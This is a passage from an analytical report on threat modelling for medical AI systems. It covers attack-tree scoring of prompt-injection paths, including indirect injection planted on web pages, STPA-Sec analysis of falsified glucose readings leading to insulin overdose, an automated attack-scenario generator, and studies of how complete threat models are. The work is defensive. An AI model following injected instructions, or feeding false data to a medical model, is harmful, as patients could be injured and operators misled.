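On the five-point scale, intercepting web traffic is at least as likely as tampering with the model, but under CVSS, interception is much harder than tampering. This seems to be mainly because the five-point ratings reflect what an attacker must know, such as the order of tasks in a clinic, and CVSS has no factor for that. For model tampering, the lower five-point rating is more believable because most outsiders can't reach the model's files or training data. A team could use the five-point ratings to decide which branches to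 examine first and CVSS to compare defences within a branch.

### More ways in, but a lower score

Oddly, the majority rule for attack complexity can lower the final score when a team finds more ways to attack. In the prompt-injection branch, four preconditions have low complexity and one has high. Suppose the team thinks of three more ways to control the prompts, all of them difficult, such as exploiting a fault that appears for a few seconds each night. There are now four of each, and a tie counts as high, so the execution's score falls from 3.89 to 2.22. The path's score falls with it, and the final score drops from 7.5 to 5.9.

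The hospital has changed nothing, and the attacker can still infect a device as easily as before. Yet the score has improved as much as it would have if the hospital had installed the guardrails, only because the team listed more attack options. Extra options don't make the attack harder, because the attacker can ignore them.

CVSS itself had a similar fault in version 3.0. Raising the harm to confidentiality from low to high could reduce one kind of score, in one example from 5.6 to 5.5. FIRST, the non-profit organisation that owns the standard, changed the formula to correct this, according to its *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 3.1 User Guide*.

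The majority rule is also easy to correct. The team can score each way in separately, using the complexity of that way in for the execution, and take the highest result. For the infected device, both steps score 3.89, so the path also scores 3.89 however many difficult alternatives the team adds. This correction doesn't change any path score in the paper's comparison of prompt-injection defences.

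### Long chains and short ones

Scoring a path by its lowest-scoring step ignores the number of steps. If an attacker needs only a stolen login, and the theft scores 2.84, the path scores 2.84. The score stays the same if the attacker must also get past a query limit, fool a filter and impersonate an outside tool, and each of those steps scores 2.84. But every extra step takes time and gives the hospital another chance to notice the attack.

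Other measures do account for path length. Schneier adds up the costs of the steps an attacker must combine. *Efficient Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (2021) finds the most likely attack by multiplying the probabilities of the steps in each alternative and choosing the highest result. If each step succeeds 80% of the time, a chain of four succeeds only 41% of the time.

Using the minimum is defensible because someone skilled enough for the hardest step can presumably manage the easier ones, so a long chain may need no more skill than a short one. *ATM* (2023) includes skill among the measures that analysts can calculate from an attack tree, along with cost, time and probability. A team at the conceptual design stage rarely has good figures for cost or probability, but it can write the number of steps beside each score and use that number to separate paths that tie.

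Taking the minimum can also make a chain look harder to exploit than it is. Suppose one flaw lets a stranger run a program on a hospital computer if a user clicks a link, and another lets anyone who already has an account on that computer take full control of it. Their exploitability scores are 2.84 and 1.83, so the minimum is 1.83. But the second flaw scores low largely because it requires access to the computer, which the first flaw provides. In an example like this, FIRST combines the exploitability of the first flaw with the impact of the second, which gives the chain a score of 8.8 instead of 7.8.

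FIRST's approach, which is guidance and not a formal part of CVSS, wouldn't suit every path. If a team always used the least restrictive step, the prompt-injection path would still score 3.89 after the hospital added guardrails, as if they had no effect. The minimum is better for that path, but the team should check whether a later step looks hard only because it needs access that an earlier step already provides.

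### Borrowed ratings

All these calculations depend on ratings of flaws in other systems, and organisations can rate the same flaw differently. For direct prompt injection, the paper borrows from CVE-2024-5184, a flaw in the EmailGPT service that lets users inject their own instructions. Synopsys' *CyRC Vulnerability Advisory* rates it as exploitable from a neighbouring network, which gives an exploitability of 2.84. CERT.hr's *CVE-2024-5184*, an entry in a Croatian vulnerability database, rates it as exploitable from any network, with an exploitability of 3.9. The paper uses the higher rating, but the difference doesn't affect its result because indirect injection scores 3.89 anyway.

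The rating for infected devices matters more, because it alone sets the preconditions at 3.89. The paper cites three flaws for this step and uses the easiest to exploit. For the flaw in Ivanti's remote-access gateways, the paper rates the attack complexity as low, but Ivanti rates it as high in MITRE's *CVE-2025-22457* (2025), which would make the exploitability 2.22. Ivanti's rating wouldn't necessarily change the total, because one of the other two flaws could still set the score.

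A remote-access gateway also does not represent a patient's phone or laptop well. Companies put gateways on the internet so that people can connect to them, whereas malware often reaches a personal device because someone opens an attachment. If infecting a device required a user's action, the exploitability of that step would be 2.84, and the path would score 6.5 instead of 7.5. Infecting a device would then tie with stealing a login and being a malicious user, so the paper's single-precondition defence, binding sessions to known devices, would not lower the path's score.

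A borrowed rating also assumes that the flaw exists. The paper gives poor authentication a score of 3.89, which measures how easy it is to attack a system whose authentication is poor. A team still designing its system doesn't know whether it will make that mistake. FIRST warns that CVSS measures severity and shouldn't be used alone to assess risk.

Some evidence suggests that the standard works for its original purpose. Mell and colleagues asked 12 experts who help maintain CVSS to compare 66 types of vulnerability, which cover 90% of the vulnerabilities in the main American database. The official scores differed from the closest scores consistent with the experts' combined opinion by 0.13 points on average and 0.40 at most. But the study tested only complete scores for single vulnerabilities, and only against expert opinion. It doesn't show that exploitability predicts how often attacks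 happen, or that a team can combine ratings along an attack path.

### Attackers who skip the precondition

One of the five preconditions for prompt injection is a malicious authorised user, who doesn't need to break in. Second login checks, known-device requirements and encryption are all meant to stop outsiders, so only the limits on each role would hinder this person. Those limits can't do much about a doctor whose job includes asking the assistant about doses.

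Suppose the hospital hardens all the other preconditions but has to leave such a doctor's exploitability at 2.84. Three of the other preconditions are now complex, so the majority rule gives the execution high complexity and the path's exploitability falls to 2.22. But shorter sessions, which hinder thieves, don't make it harder for the doctor to type a prompt. If the team scores the doctor's path separately, its exploitability stays at 2.84 and the final score is 6.5 instead of 5.9.

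Indirect prompt injection is a bigger problem for the paper's tree. The tree requires every attacker to control the user's prompts first, even one who works through an outside source. But an attacker who hides an instruction on a web page that the assistant reads doesn't need a stolen login, an infected phone or any of the other three preconditions. If the hospital made all five preconditions harder to meet, its score could fall from 7.5 to 5.3 while this attack remained as easy as before.

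A team can correct this by giving indirect injection its own branch, with unchecked outside text as the precondition. If that step is as easy as the injection itself, the branch scores 3.89, and the overall score stays at 7.5 even after the hospital hardens the other five preconditions. If the guardrails also covered outside text, they would lower both branches to 2.22. The hospital should therefore start with the guardrails if its assistant reads such text.

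## Working backwards from harm to the patient

An attack tree starts from an attacker's goal, so it leaves out harm that nobody intended. But a diabetes app that records the same high blood-sugar reading twice could recommend too much insulin, whether an attacker or a programming mistake caused the duplicate. Mitra and colleagues list a recall of 126,271 units of the Dario glucose app for duplicate readings.

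Systems-theoretic process analysis for security (STPA-Sec) covers both kinds of cause. The team first lists the outcomes it cannot accept, then works back through the system to find what could produce them. According to Yu (2021), in *Data-flow-based adaption of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis*, Young and Leveson presented the method in 2013 as an extension of STPA, which engineers use to prevent accidents.

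### From an overdose back to a false reading

The d-Nav app, which recommends insulin doses to people with diabetes, is a good example because patients can follow its advice without involving a doctor.

The team starts with losses, meaning outcomes that the people who depend on the system would find unacceptable. For d-Nav, the obvious loss is that a patient is injured or dies.

The next step is to identify hazards. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if the surrounding conditions are bad enough. Here, the hazard is that the patient receives more insulin than they need, and the bad conditions might be that they are asleep and alone. (Yu calls this a vulnerability, but "hazard" avoids confusion with weaknesses such as a shared password.) Reversing the hazard gives a constraint, which is a rule the system must obey. In this case, the system must not give a patient more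 insulin than they need.

Next, the team draws the control structure, which shows who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback each controller gets. In one version of d-Nav, a glucose meter sends readings over Wi-Fi to a cloud server, where the model calculates a dose. The server sends the dose figure to the patient's phone, and the patient or a pump injects that amount. The next glucose reading is the feedback.

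The team then takes each control action, such as giving insulin, and considers four ways in which it could be unsafe.

| How the action could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody takes it when it is necessary | The patient's blood sugar is very high, but the app recommends no insulin |
| Someone takes it when it is harmful | The patient's blood sugar is normal, but the app recommends a large dose |
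| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The app recommends a dose based on a reading from before the patient went running |
| It lasts too long or stops too soon | The pump continues after the patient's blood sugar has fallen |

Finally, the team looks for loss scenarios, which are the possible causes of each unsafe action. The app might recommend a large dose because an attacker changed the reading as it crossed the Wi-Fi network, the meter was faulty, or the patient typed 210 instead of 120.

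Suppose the patient's blood sugar is at the target of 120 mg/dL, and each unit of insulin lowers it by 40. If the model receives a false reading of 200, it will recommend (200 − 120) ÷ 40 = 2 units. The patient's blood sugar will then fall to about 40, which is dangerously low.

The app could refuse to recommend more than one unit until the patient has taken a second reading. This would catch many typing mistakes and some faults in the meter. But an attacker on the Wi-Fi network could change both readings, so the patient should also compare the number on the meter's screen with the one in the app.

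### What recalls and accident reports can add

A team designing a new device has no accidents involving that device to study, but it can learn from similar devices. Mitra and colleagues built tools to search the FDA's databases of recalls and adverse events, and two public databases of security vulnerabilities. An adverse event is a malfunction, injury or death that a manufacturer, hospital or other user has reported.

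They found more than 1,460 adverse-event reports about machine-learning devices from 2015 to 2024. About 92% involved malfunctions and 7.8% injuries. Roughly 61% of the reported problems were poor or inaccurate inputs and readings, or false negatives, in which a device misses something that is there. The most common problem was poor image quality, with 421 reports.

None of the examples described was an attack, so the reports don't show how often people attack these devices. They also don't show how often the devices fail, because the database contains only what people choose or are required to report, and 295 entries don't name a problem. The reports are still useful for STPA-Sec because they show that bad data reach medical models, and some describe what went wrong next. In one, a heart monitor's algorithm dismissed an episode of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, as false.

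Some of the recalls relate directly to security. One, in FDA's highest risk class, concerned remote controllers for insulin pumps and affected over 90,000 users. Another covered more than 64,000 pumps that a stranger nearby might have been able to connect to and use to change the patient's insulin delivery. Neither recall involved an AI model, but a similar pump could be the last step in a system that uses one.

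Mitra and colleagues also examined 140 records of medical device vulnerabilities from 1999 to 2018. Common problems included badly managed passwords and weak access control, and 18 of the vulnerabilities had public exploits. In a separate manual review of 15 machine-learning devices, they judged that 11 could be fed false data, which could cause harm ranging from loss of vision to death. They based these judgements on known weaknesses, mostly in connected equipment, and did not attack the devices.

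To apply this method before a device goes on sale, the analyst adapts a template of the control structure. The designers fill in two questionnaires, one about the meters, phones and other equipment that will work with the device, and one about the technologies inside them. The tools then search for known weaknesses and past accidents, and a language model describes how an attacker could use a specific weakness to cause a specific hazard.

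For d-Nav, the researchers chose dangerously low blood sugar as the hazard and an unpatched Wi-Fi router as the entry point. The language model produced nine steps. The attacker finds the patient's network, breaks into the router, then intercepts and changes the readings. The attacker also studies d-Nav's model to work out which false value will do the most harm, and the patient gets too much insulin. The list has the attacker work out the false value after sending it, when that step should come first. An analyst would probably notice the mistake, but it shows why someone has to read the output.

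### Automating the search for false data

*SAMD* (Hallajiyan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a more automatic tool that many of the same researchers built later. The analyst supplies the control structure, a description of the device, the machine-learning technique and its known weaknesses, and the usual stages of an attack.

The tool first searches the device's documents for technologies, such as Bluetooth or an operating system. For each one, it retrieves the ten most recent entries in the CVE catalogue. A language model decides whether each vulnerability could let an attacker feed false data to the medical model, then writes an attack scenario in five fixed stages, from reconnaissance to the effect on the patient.

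Hallajiyan and colleagues tested it on five FDA-cleared devices. In the table, "flagged" means the tool marked a vulnerability as relevant, and "confirmed" means the researchers also judged it relevant.

| Device | What it does | Flagged | Confirmed | Scenarios judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d-Nav | Recommends insulin doses | 9 | 4 | 100% |
| ABMD | Measures bone density from CT scans | 8 | 6 | 100% |
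| IDx-DR v2.3 | Detects diabetic eye disease | 22 | 17 | 76.5% |
| KIDScore D3 | Assesses embryos | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Oxehealth Vital Signs | Measures pulse and breathing from video | 17 | 8 | 100% |

The IDx-DR scenario that the paper gives in full starts with a flaw in a program for viewing medical images. An attacker gets into the clinic's network, perhaps by phishing, and uses the flaw to take control of the program. The attacker then changes the exposure of the eye images so that the model misjudges how severe the disease is. The designer could respond by checking that images are authentic, or by telling clinics not to use that viewer.

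The paper reports an average accuracy of 95.3% for the scenarios, but this gives each device equal weight, so KIDScore's single scenario counts as much as all 17 of IDx-DR's. Counting every scenario equally gives 32 correct out of 36, or 89%. The researchers had removed the 21 false alarms by hand before this stage. If they had left them in, and the tool had written a useless scenario for each, only 32 of 57 scenarios would have been correct, or 56%.

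Two other language models classified the scenarios as correct or incorrect by checking whether each step fitted the device and the vulnerability. This is much easier than showing that the attack would work.

It is harder to tell what the tool missed. The researchers checked 22 of the 108 vulnerabilities it had rejected and found none that were relevant. That is encouraging, but if five of the 108 had been relevant, a sample of 22 would have missed all five about 31% of the time. The tool also considers only the ten latest entries for each technology, and 35 of the 36 confirmed vulnerabilities dated from 2025. Hospitals often keep old equipment, so the tool may miss older vulnerabilities that still affect them.

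The tool took just over three minutes for IDx-DR, while the researchers estimate that a person would need about five and a half hours. Hallajiyan and colleagues recommend that a person review the results, but even if that takes an hour, the tool saves more than four hours.

The tool is hard to use at the conceptual design stage, mainly because it needs the names of technologies. It found all 30 that the documents mentioned, but manufacturers keep many details out of public documents, and a team that hasn't chosen its components has nothing to enter. The tool also covers only false data sent to a finished model, so it won't identify training data poisoning or model theft.

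### The same system, examined two ways

A team using STRIDE on d-Nav would go through the diagram one element at a time and list tampering as a threat when it reached the flow of readings from the meter to the cloud. With STPA-Sec, the team would start with the overdose and reach the tampered reading later, as one of several causes.

| | STRIDE, element by element | STPA-Sec |
|---|---|---|
| What the team finds first | Someone could change a reading in transit | The patient could receive too much insulin |
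| What else it finds easily | Stolen readings, a copied model | Doses at the wrong time, and safe actions that are dangerous together |
| What it tends to miss | Accidents, and what a changed reading does to the patient | Leaks, and data that play no part in controlling the dose |
| What the team must know | The system's parts, data flows and trust boundaries | How people decide on a dose, who can override it and what would hurt the patient |

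For example, a pump might deliver the recommended two units while the patient, who has read the same advice on the phone, injects two more. The app, the pump and the patient have all done what they were supposed to. Nobody has spoofed or tampered with anything, so a team using STRIDE would have no reason to record this threat.

Sahay, Sepulveda Estay and colleagues (2022), in *A Comparative Risk Analysis on CyberShip System with STPA-Sec, STRIDE and CORAS*, found a similar difference when they applied both methods to a ship. With STPA-Sec, they identified 17 unsafe control actions for the pump that fills the ballast tanks. In some, the pump works properly but acts on a wrong value and unbalances the ship. They often gave a compromised engine controller as the cause without showing how anyone could compromise it. STRIDE was better for listing threats to each component but did not cover physical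 safety. The same researchers carried out both analyses, so one may have influenced the other.

Yu argues that STPA-Sec gives too little attention to confidentiality, because someone who secretly reads data doesn't change any control action. Whether an analysis finds such threats depends partly on which losses the team lists at the start. When Yu tested STPA-Sec on a digital car key, the list included leaks of sensitive information, and the analysis found a case in which a phone registers successfully but reveals the owner's password. A hospital should therefore include exposed patient data in its list of losses.

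Poisoning of the training data is also easy to miss, because training isn't part of the loop that produces tonight's dose. The team can add a second, slower loop in which data scientists control the model and use test results as feedback. "Approve the new model" is then a control action, and it is unsafe if someone has poisoned the data.

STPA-Sec and STRIDE work well together. *Extending STPA with STRIDE to identify cybersecurity loss scenarios* (de Souza, César and colleagues, 2020) combines STPA with STRIDE because STPA has no threat model of its own. Sahay and colleagues also recommend using STRIDE threats as input to STPA-Sec. For d-Nav, the team could use STPA-Sec to work back from the harm to "the model receives a reading that is too high", then apply STRIDE to the meter, the Wi-Fi link and the server to find how an attacker could cause it. Sahay and colleagues point out that neither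 method measures how easy an attack is, so the team would still have to score the results.

Both methods suit the conceptual design stage. According to 2021 slides from the International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE), the purpose of STPA-Sec is to find security requirements at that stage. It requires people who know how patients and staff will use the system, but not product names or firewall rules. Hallajiyan and colleagues think manufacturers can identify losses, hazards and control actions themselves, but need security expertise to decide when an action is unsafe and what constraints to set. A diabetes nurse could probably help with those decisions too.

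### Why probability works for accidents but not for attackers

Manufacturers already analyse harm to patients under ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices. The standard, like NIST, defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity, according to *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024). Manufacturers can often estimate the probability for accidents. If a meter has given a dangerously high reading in 1 of every 1,000 tests, it will probably do so at about the same rate next year.

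An attacker's behaviour is much less regular. There may be no attacks for ten years and then hundreds in the week after someone publishes a working method. Attackers also respond to defences, so blocking one route may just send them to another.

Attackers can defeat backups that work well against accidents. Suppose a patient uses two meters, each wrong once in 1,000 tests. If the faults are independent, both will be wrong together about once in a million tests. But if both meters send their readings over the same Wi-Fi network, an attacker who controls it can change both as easily as one, so the one-in-a-million figure doesn't apply to that attack.

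Past harm is a poor guide too. In June 2019, the FDA and Medtronic warned that someone nearby could use a weakness in the radio connection of certain insulin pumps to change their settings. According to *Regulatory Approaches to Cybersecurity Risk Management for AI-Enabled Medical Device Software*, there were no confirmed cases of harm to patients, so an estimate based only on past harm would have put the risk at zero. The FDA and Medtronic still recommended replacing the older pumps.

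One way around the problem is to assume that every attack will happen. *A New Methodology for Information Security Risk Assessment for Medical Devices* (2020) describes an earlier scoring system that set the probability of each attack to 1. This is cautious, but risks can then be ranked only by severity, so a fatal attack that requires an hour alone with the pump scores the same as one anybody could carry out over the internet.

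In its guidance on devices already on the market, FDA accepts that approach but, as in its design guidance, prefers exploitability, which manufacturers can score with CVSS. The manufacturer then compares exploitability with the severity of harm to the patient, which can range from "negligible" (temporary discomfort) to "catastrophic" (death), and must classify the risk as either controlled or uncontrolled. FDA doesn't count a loss of confidential information as patient harm for this purpose, so a hospital needs another way to assess leaks.

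### Joining security and safety

The FDA recommends separate security and safety risk assessments, and asks manufacturers to explain how they transfer risks from the security assessment to the safety assessment. European guidance sorts risks into three groups, according to *On Medical Device Cybersecurity Compliance in EU* (2021). The table applies these groups to the insulin app.

| Kind of risk | Example | Who should assess it |
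|---|---|---|
| Security risk with no effect on safety | Someone copies the model to sell it | Security team |
| Security risk that affects safety | Someone changes a glucose reading | Both teams |
| Safety risk unrelated to security | The meter's battery runs out | Safety team |

Teams can mishandle the middle group. The safety team may leave out ransomware because it looks like an IT problem, while the security team may record it as lost data without asking how long patients can manage without the app. *Consideration of Cybersecurity Risks in the Benefit-Risk Analysis of Medical Devices* notes that, under ISO 14971, manufacturers should consider security risks because they can lead to harm.

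The standards give less help with the handover between security and safety teams. *A modular risk management framework for integrating cybersecurity and patient safety* finds that two documents meant to connect the processes, AAMI TIR57 and IEC 81001-5-1, do not define what information the teams should exchange or when one should alert the other. *Supporting Cybersecurity Risk Management for Medical Devices via the SECUMAN Ontology* (2026) proposes a machine-readable vocabulary for security risks as a basis for linking security and safety documents later.

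A shared list of hazards from STPA-Sec would be a simple start. The safety team rates the severity of "the patient receives too much insulin" once. For each attack that could cause it, the security team records the hazard's number and how exploitable the attack is. If the safety team later changes the severity rating, everyone can see which attacks to reconsider.

The teams also have to check each other's remedies, because FDA warns that a control for one kind of risk can create another. Locking the app after five wrong passwords will slow down a thief, but it could also shut out a patient confused by low blood sugar. The designers could keep the latest reading and the emergency instructions visible on the locked screen, and require the password only to change the dose settings.

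## How complete and reliable these threat models are

Nobody has a full list of the threats to a hospital's AI system, so a team can't check its threat model against one. Jaal and Bahsi say this is why they asked experts to review their results. A 2018 review by Tuma, Calikli and Scandariato, *Threat analysis of software systems*, found limited validation and little quality control of results across threat analysis methods.

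A threat model is correct if its threats apply to the system, complete if it leaves out nothing important, and useful if it helps designers decide what to build. Agreement means that another team would produce much the same list. A threat model can have some of these qualities without the others. For example, a list containing only "someone could steal the patient database" is correct, and most other teams would agree with it, but it is far from complete, and it isn't useful because the designers already knew about that threat.

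Researchers measure correctness and completeness with two fractions:

Precision = correct threats listed ÷ all threats listed

Recall = correct threats listed ÷ all correct threats, listed or not

Suppose a system has 50 real threats and a team lists 25, of which 20 are real. The list's precision is 80% (20 of 25) and its recall is 40% (20 of 50). To calculate recall, researchers need to know about all 50, so they draw up a reference list and treat it as complete.

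### What four experts confirmed

Jaal sent four experts the diagram, the list of threats and a 27-question questionnaire that would take 20 to 30 minutes. The experts averaged more than five years' experience in security, machine learning or both. One had worked mostly in defence and healthcare, and another was researching privacy in machine learning for healthcare. Jaal and Bahsi found them through their professional networks and required their names, although the thesis doesn't publish them, so some may have been more polite than strangers would have been.

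All four thought the diagram made sense in general. Three wanted performance monitoring to start earlier, during tuning, so that staff could retune a weak model. One suggested splitting the model registry in two. Changes like these can add threats. For example, if monitoring results go back to the tuning team, an attacker who alters them could mislead the team into releasing a bad model.

The experts answered eleven questions about whether each distinct threat on the list was relevant, and all of them agreed that every threat was. This is reasonable evidence that the list is correct, but most of the questions described the harm, such as danger to patients, which made it easy to say yes. Jaal could have included a few threats that didn't apply, such as prompt injection in a system with no language model. If the experts had judged those relevant too, their agreement on the others would mean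 much less.

Only one question asked directly what was missing. The table gives the experts' suggestions about the threat list.

| Suggestion | Experts | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Insiders or rogue employees | 2 | Left out, but Jaal and Bahsi later said they could reconsider insiders |
| More on privilege escalation | 1 | Left out, but Jaal and Bahsi later said they could reconsider it |
| Backdoors | 1 | Left out, but Jaal and Bahsi later accepted that they could affect model development |
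| Human error and physical attacks | 1 | Left out |
| An impact for each threat | 1 | Left for future work |
| Threats to generative AI, if the system used it | 1 | Left out, because the system doesn't use it |

Jaal left out insiders, backdoors, privilege escalation, human error and physical attacks because they are not specific to AI. That is an odd reason, since five of the eleven distinct threats on the list are also conventional.

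The thesis nevertheless concludes that "all the relevant AI/ML-specific threats have been identified." The survey can't support this, because an expert who approves eleven threats hasn't ruled out others. The experts also seem to have missed that the list has no entry for changed predictions, since none of the comments Jaal reports mentions it.

Jaal also says that the analysis covered all the relevant threats in published reports on AI security. But Jaal used such reports to find the threats, so this shows only that the list was up to date with known attacks. It is fairer to conclude that four informed people thought the listed threats were worth considering.

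The later work on language models has had even less checking of this kind. In their goal-driven risk study of March 2026, Nagaraja and Bahsi left validation by healthcare and security professionals to future work. Their attack trees, and those in *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, start from the threats they listed in 2025, so a threat missing from that list could easily be missing from the trees too. Working from goals may reveal some gaps, but it can't guarantee that none remain, although Nagaraja and Bahsi write that linking components to threats and threats to goals "ensures that no critical area of the system is overlooked".

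### How many threats do people miss?

Experiments with students give a better idea of the error rates. Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, in *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, observed 57 master's students over three years. After three lectures, teams of three to five applied STRIDE to a system for publishing newspapers online. They had about ten days to draw a data flow diagram, search for threats with Microsoft's attack-tree patterns, and describe each threat in a short scenario.

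In the first two years, the ten student teams listed an average of 21 correct threats and 5 incorrect ones, and missed 39. Their average precision was 0.81 and their average recall 0.36. In the third year, four teams analysed a version of the system with login and access controls, and scored 0.76 for precision and 0.31 for recall. The students didn't seem to realise how much they had missed.

Teams took about 33 minutes to find each correct threat, not counting the time to write it up. Those that worked longer didn't reliably find more. The teams missed almost three times as many denial-of-service threats as they found, and about half of the repudiation threats they reported were wrong.

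The reference list comes from Microsoft's patterns, which cover ordinary software. If it were used to mark a threat model of a medical AI system, a team could score 100% without mentioning poisoned training data. A recall of 0.36 therefore means that a team found 36% of the threats on the list, and the share of all possible threats it found could be lower.

Tuma and Scandariato (2018), in *Two architectural threat analysis techniques compared*, tested whether it is better to search element by element or to follow the data flows (STRIDE-per-interaction). Their 110 students worked in small teams and had about four hours. Mbaka and Tuma (2022), in *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants*, repeated the experiment with 45 students, nearly all in pairs, who had about two hours to analyse a home monitoring system. They report the results of both experiments:

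| Experiment | Method | Correct threats per team | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuma and Scandariato | By element | 14.3 | 0.62 |
| Tuma and Scandariato | By interaction | 11.6 | 0.58 |
| Mbaka and Tuma | By element | 5.3 | 0.40 |
| Mbaka and Tuma | By interaction | 5.9 | 0.43 |

The method that was more precise in the original experiment was slightly less precise in the replication, and neither difference was statistically significant. The original experiment did find a significant difference in recall, which the replication didn't measure. Mbaka and Tuma also tested whether the two methods were equally precise, but couldn't show that they were. A hospital can therefore reasonably choose between them on other grounds, such as the size of the system.

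Precision in the replication was low partly because Mbaka and Tuma counted a threat as wrong if the students didn't describe it properly. One team listed 70 threats, of which only 7 were correct.

Professionals might do better, since only about 20% of the students in the replication had a background in security. But *Finding security threats that matter*, by Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, reports that security expertise had only a small effect on the quality of results in two industrial case studies.

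### Would another team find the same threats?

The students' results varied widely in Scandariato and colleagues' study. One team found 53 threats and missed 2, while another found 8 and missed 52. The two teams had chosen different parts of the system, which may explain some of the difference.

These totals don't show whether two teams found the same threats. A hospital can check this by having two teams work separately and comparing their lists. The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many threats both teams missed. Biologists use the same calculation to estimate the number of fish in a lake from two catches.

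Suppose one team finds 20 threats and the other finds 18, with 12 on both lists. The second team found 12 of the first team's 20, or 60%. If its 18 threats are also 60% of all the threats, there are 30 in total. Together the teams have found 26, so about four are still missing. The real number is probably higher, because teams that use the same checklist tend to miss the same things. Choosing teams with different backgrounds would help.

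### Beginners with ThreatFinderAI

Von der Assen and colleagues tested whether ThreatFinderAI, the tool that suggests threats from a diagram, could help people with no security knowledge. Seven participants watched a video tutorial, learned about the healthcare data platform that four experts had modelled by hand, and used the tool to build their own threat models.

The experts judged that four of the seven participants had found all the relevant threats. The four were two data scientists, a software graduate and a pharmacist, who found the threats despite having trouble identifying the system's assets. Participants rated the tool's usability between 45 and 85 out of 100, with an average of 62.

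This is encouraging, but the participants had an easier task than the experts. Every threat on the experts' list was already in the tool's collection, so the participants had to recognise threats rather than think of them. A participant who accepted every suggestion might also have found all the relevant threats, along with many irrelevant ones. The paper doesn't report how many irrelevant threats the participants kept, so their precision is unknown. The study also had no comparison group working without the tool, so it is hard to say how much the tool helped.

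### Does the result help designers?

A threat model can miss a lot and still improve a design. In the third year of their study, Scandariato and colleagues asked the teams to write requirements for logins and access control before and after using STRIDE. In the first round, all four teams neglected the login requirements and assumed that some kind of login existed. After using STRIDE, teams asked for hard-to-guess passwords, sessions that expired and protection for passwords in transit. No team did the second round without STRIDE, so some of the improvement may have come from thinking about the same system twice.

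Designers also need to know which threats matter most. In the industrial case studies, Tuma and colleagues worked with 15 people at two automotive organisations. At each organisation, two teams analysed the same system, one using STRIDE, which left risk until the end, and the other using eSTRIDE, a version that considers risk from the start. The teams found the same number of threats with either method in the time available, but those using eSTRIDE found twice as many high-priority ones. With only four teams, the exact ratio isn't reliable, but a hospital with one week for threat modelling has good reason to consider risk early.

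The wording of a threat also affects how easily developers can act on it. Jawad, Assal and Jaskolka (2024) interviewed 15 people, mainly software engineers and security experts, about threat reports that two tools had generated for a healthcare system, to learn what information readers could act on. "Anyone on the ward network can change the query, so the central system should sign it" is much easier to act on than "tampering with the query", because it includes who could make the change and how to protect against it.

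*Threat modeling state of practice in Dutch organizations* (Verreydt, Yskout and colleagues, 2024) notes that few studies examine how people apply threat modelling in practice. One exception in healthcare is a 2024 study by Thompson and colleagues of how security experts model threats to medical devices. Its title includes a complaint about "rabbit holes" that the speaker is "not allowed to go down". If a deadline or a narrow scope stops experts from following up their ideas, the threat model can omit a threat that someone thought of.

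### Language models as analysts

*LLMs' Suitability for Network Security* (2025) tested how well five language models could sort threats to 5G mobile networks into the six STRIDE types. The best accuracy was 72%. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok-2 had higher precision but lower recall than Gemini 2.5 Pro and Sonar. According to the paper, wrong or invented answers could lead people to leave out a necessary defence or pay for an unnecessary one.

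This is weak evidence on whether a language model could draft a threat model for a hospital. The language models were given the threats and only had to label them, and a wrong label may do no harm because the STRIDE types overlap. They also date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones are much more capable.

SAMD, the tool that looks for ways to feed false data to medical devices, gives more relevant evidence. The researchers confirmed 63% of the vulnerabilities that its language model flagged. That is lower than the 81% the students achieved on a very different task, but checking a suggestion usually takes much less time than finding a threat from scratch. The students missed nearly eight times as many threats as they invented, so a team may gain more from extra suggestions than it loses by discarding bad ones. The team should finish its own list first, so that the model's suggestions don't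 limit what people look for.

Nagaraja and Bahsi plan to explore language models for building attack trees and estimating likelihoods. A good test would give a model and several expert teams the same unpublished design, and have judges mark the results without knowing their source. With a published design such as Jaal's, the model might reproduce threats from its training data.

### What testing a built model can add

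At the design stage, a team can write that someone might work out which patients were in the training data. Once the model exists, the team can measure how often such guesses succeed. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* uses four tests of this kind:

| Test | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Small changes to the input | How much worse the predictions become when an attacker shifts the data in the most harmful direction |
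| Boundary attack | How many small steps it takes to change the model's answer |
| Membership inference | How accurately an attacker can tell training patients from other patients |
| Calibration | Whether predicted risks match real ones, for example whether about 70 in 100 patients with a predicted risk of 70% die |

In the paper, the tests were applied to models that identify breast cancer or predict deaths in intensive care. Their combined security scores ranged from 55.6 to 90.4. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring models could have identical data flow diagrams.

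Tests can also show that a planned remedy doesn't work as expected. One group of models included a standard correction to make predicted risks more accurate. For breast cancer, the corrected model had a higher calibration error (0.050) than a simpler model without the correction (0.032), but for deaths in intensive care it was much better than the simpler one.

AI agents wrote and ran the tests from a written specification. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 each completed all 18 of their runs, which cost $12 in total for Claude and $8 for GPT-4.1. The older GPT-4o completed 11, and one of its failures was an arithmetic error in the final score. At these prices, a hospital could repeat the tests every time it retrains a model, though someone should check the results.

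A good test result doesn't rule out an attack. According to the paper, its method for membership inference can substantially underestimate how much a model reveals. The tests also start with a finished model and full access to it, so they don't show who could reach the model in the hospital, replace its file or change its training data. The design-stage threat model has to identify these people, and testers can also use it to decide which attacks matter most.

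### Do combined models find more than separate ones?

None of these experiments tests the main reason for combining conventional and AI-specific threats. Jaal and Bahsi criticise earlier work for treating the two kinds separately, but their experts reviewed only the combined list, so the survey can't show whether two separate analyses would have found the same threats.

Researchers could settle this by giving many teams the same design for a hospital system. Every team would have a security specialist, a machine-learning specialist and the same number of hours. In one group of teams, the specialists would build a single threat model together. In another, they would work separately and someone else would merge their lists. In a third, they would work separately and then spend the last hour discussing their lists, which would show whether any benefit comes from the shared model or from talking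 to each other.

The researchers would first plant some weaknesses in the design. Finding several of these should require both kinds of expertise, such as a shared login that lets an attacker change training labels. Judges who didn't know how each team had worked would score each team's results against the planted weaknesses and every other valid threat that any team found.

The most important measure would be the number of complete attack paths. If the judges counted only individual threats, a merged list that didn't connect a stolen login to the poisoning it makes possible could score as well as a combined model.

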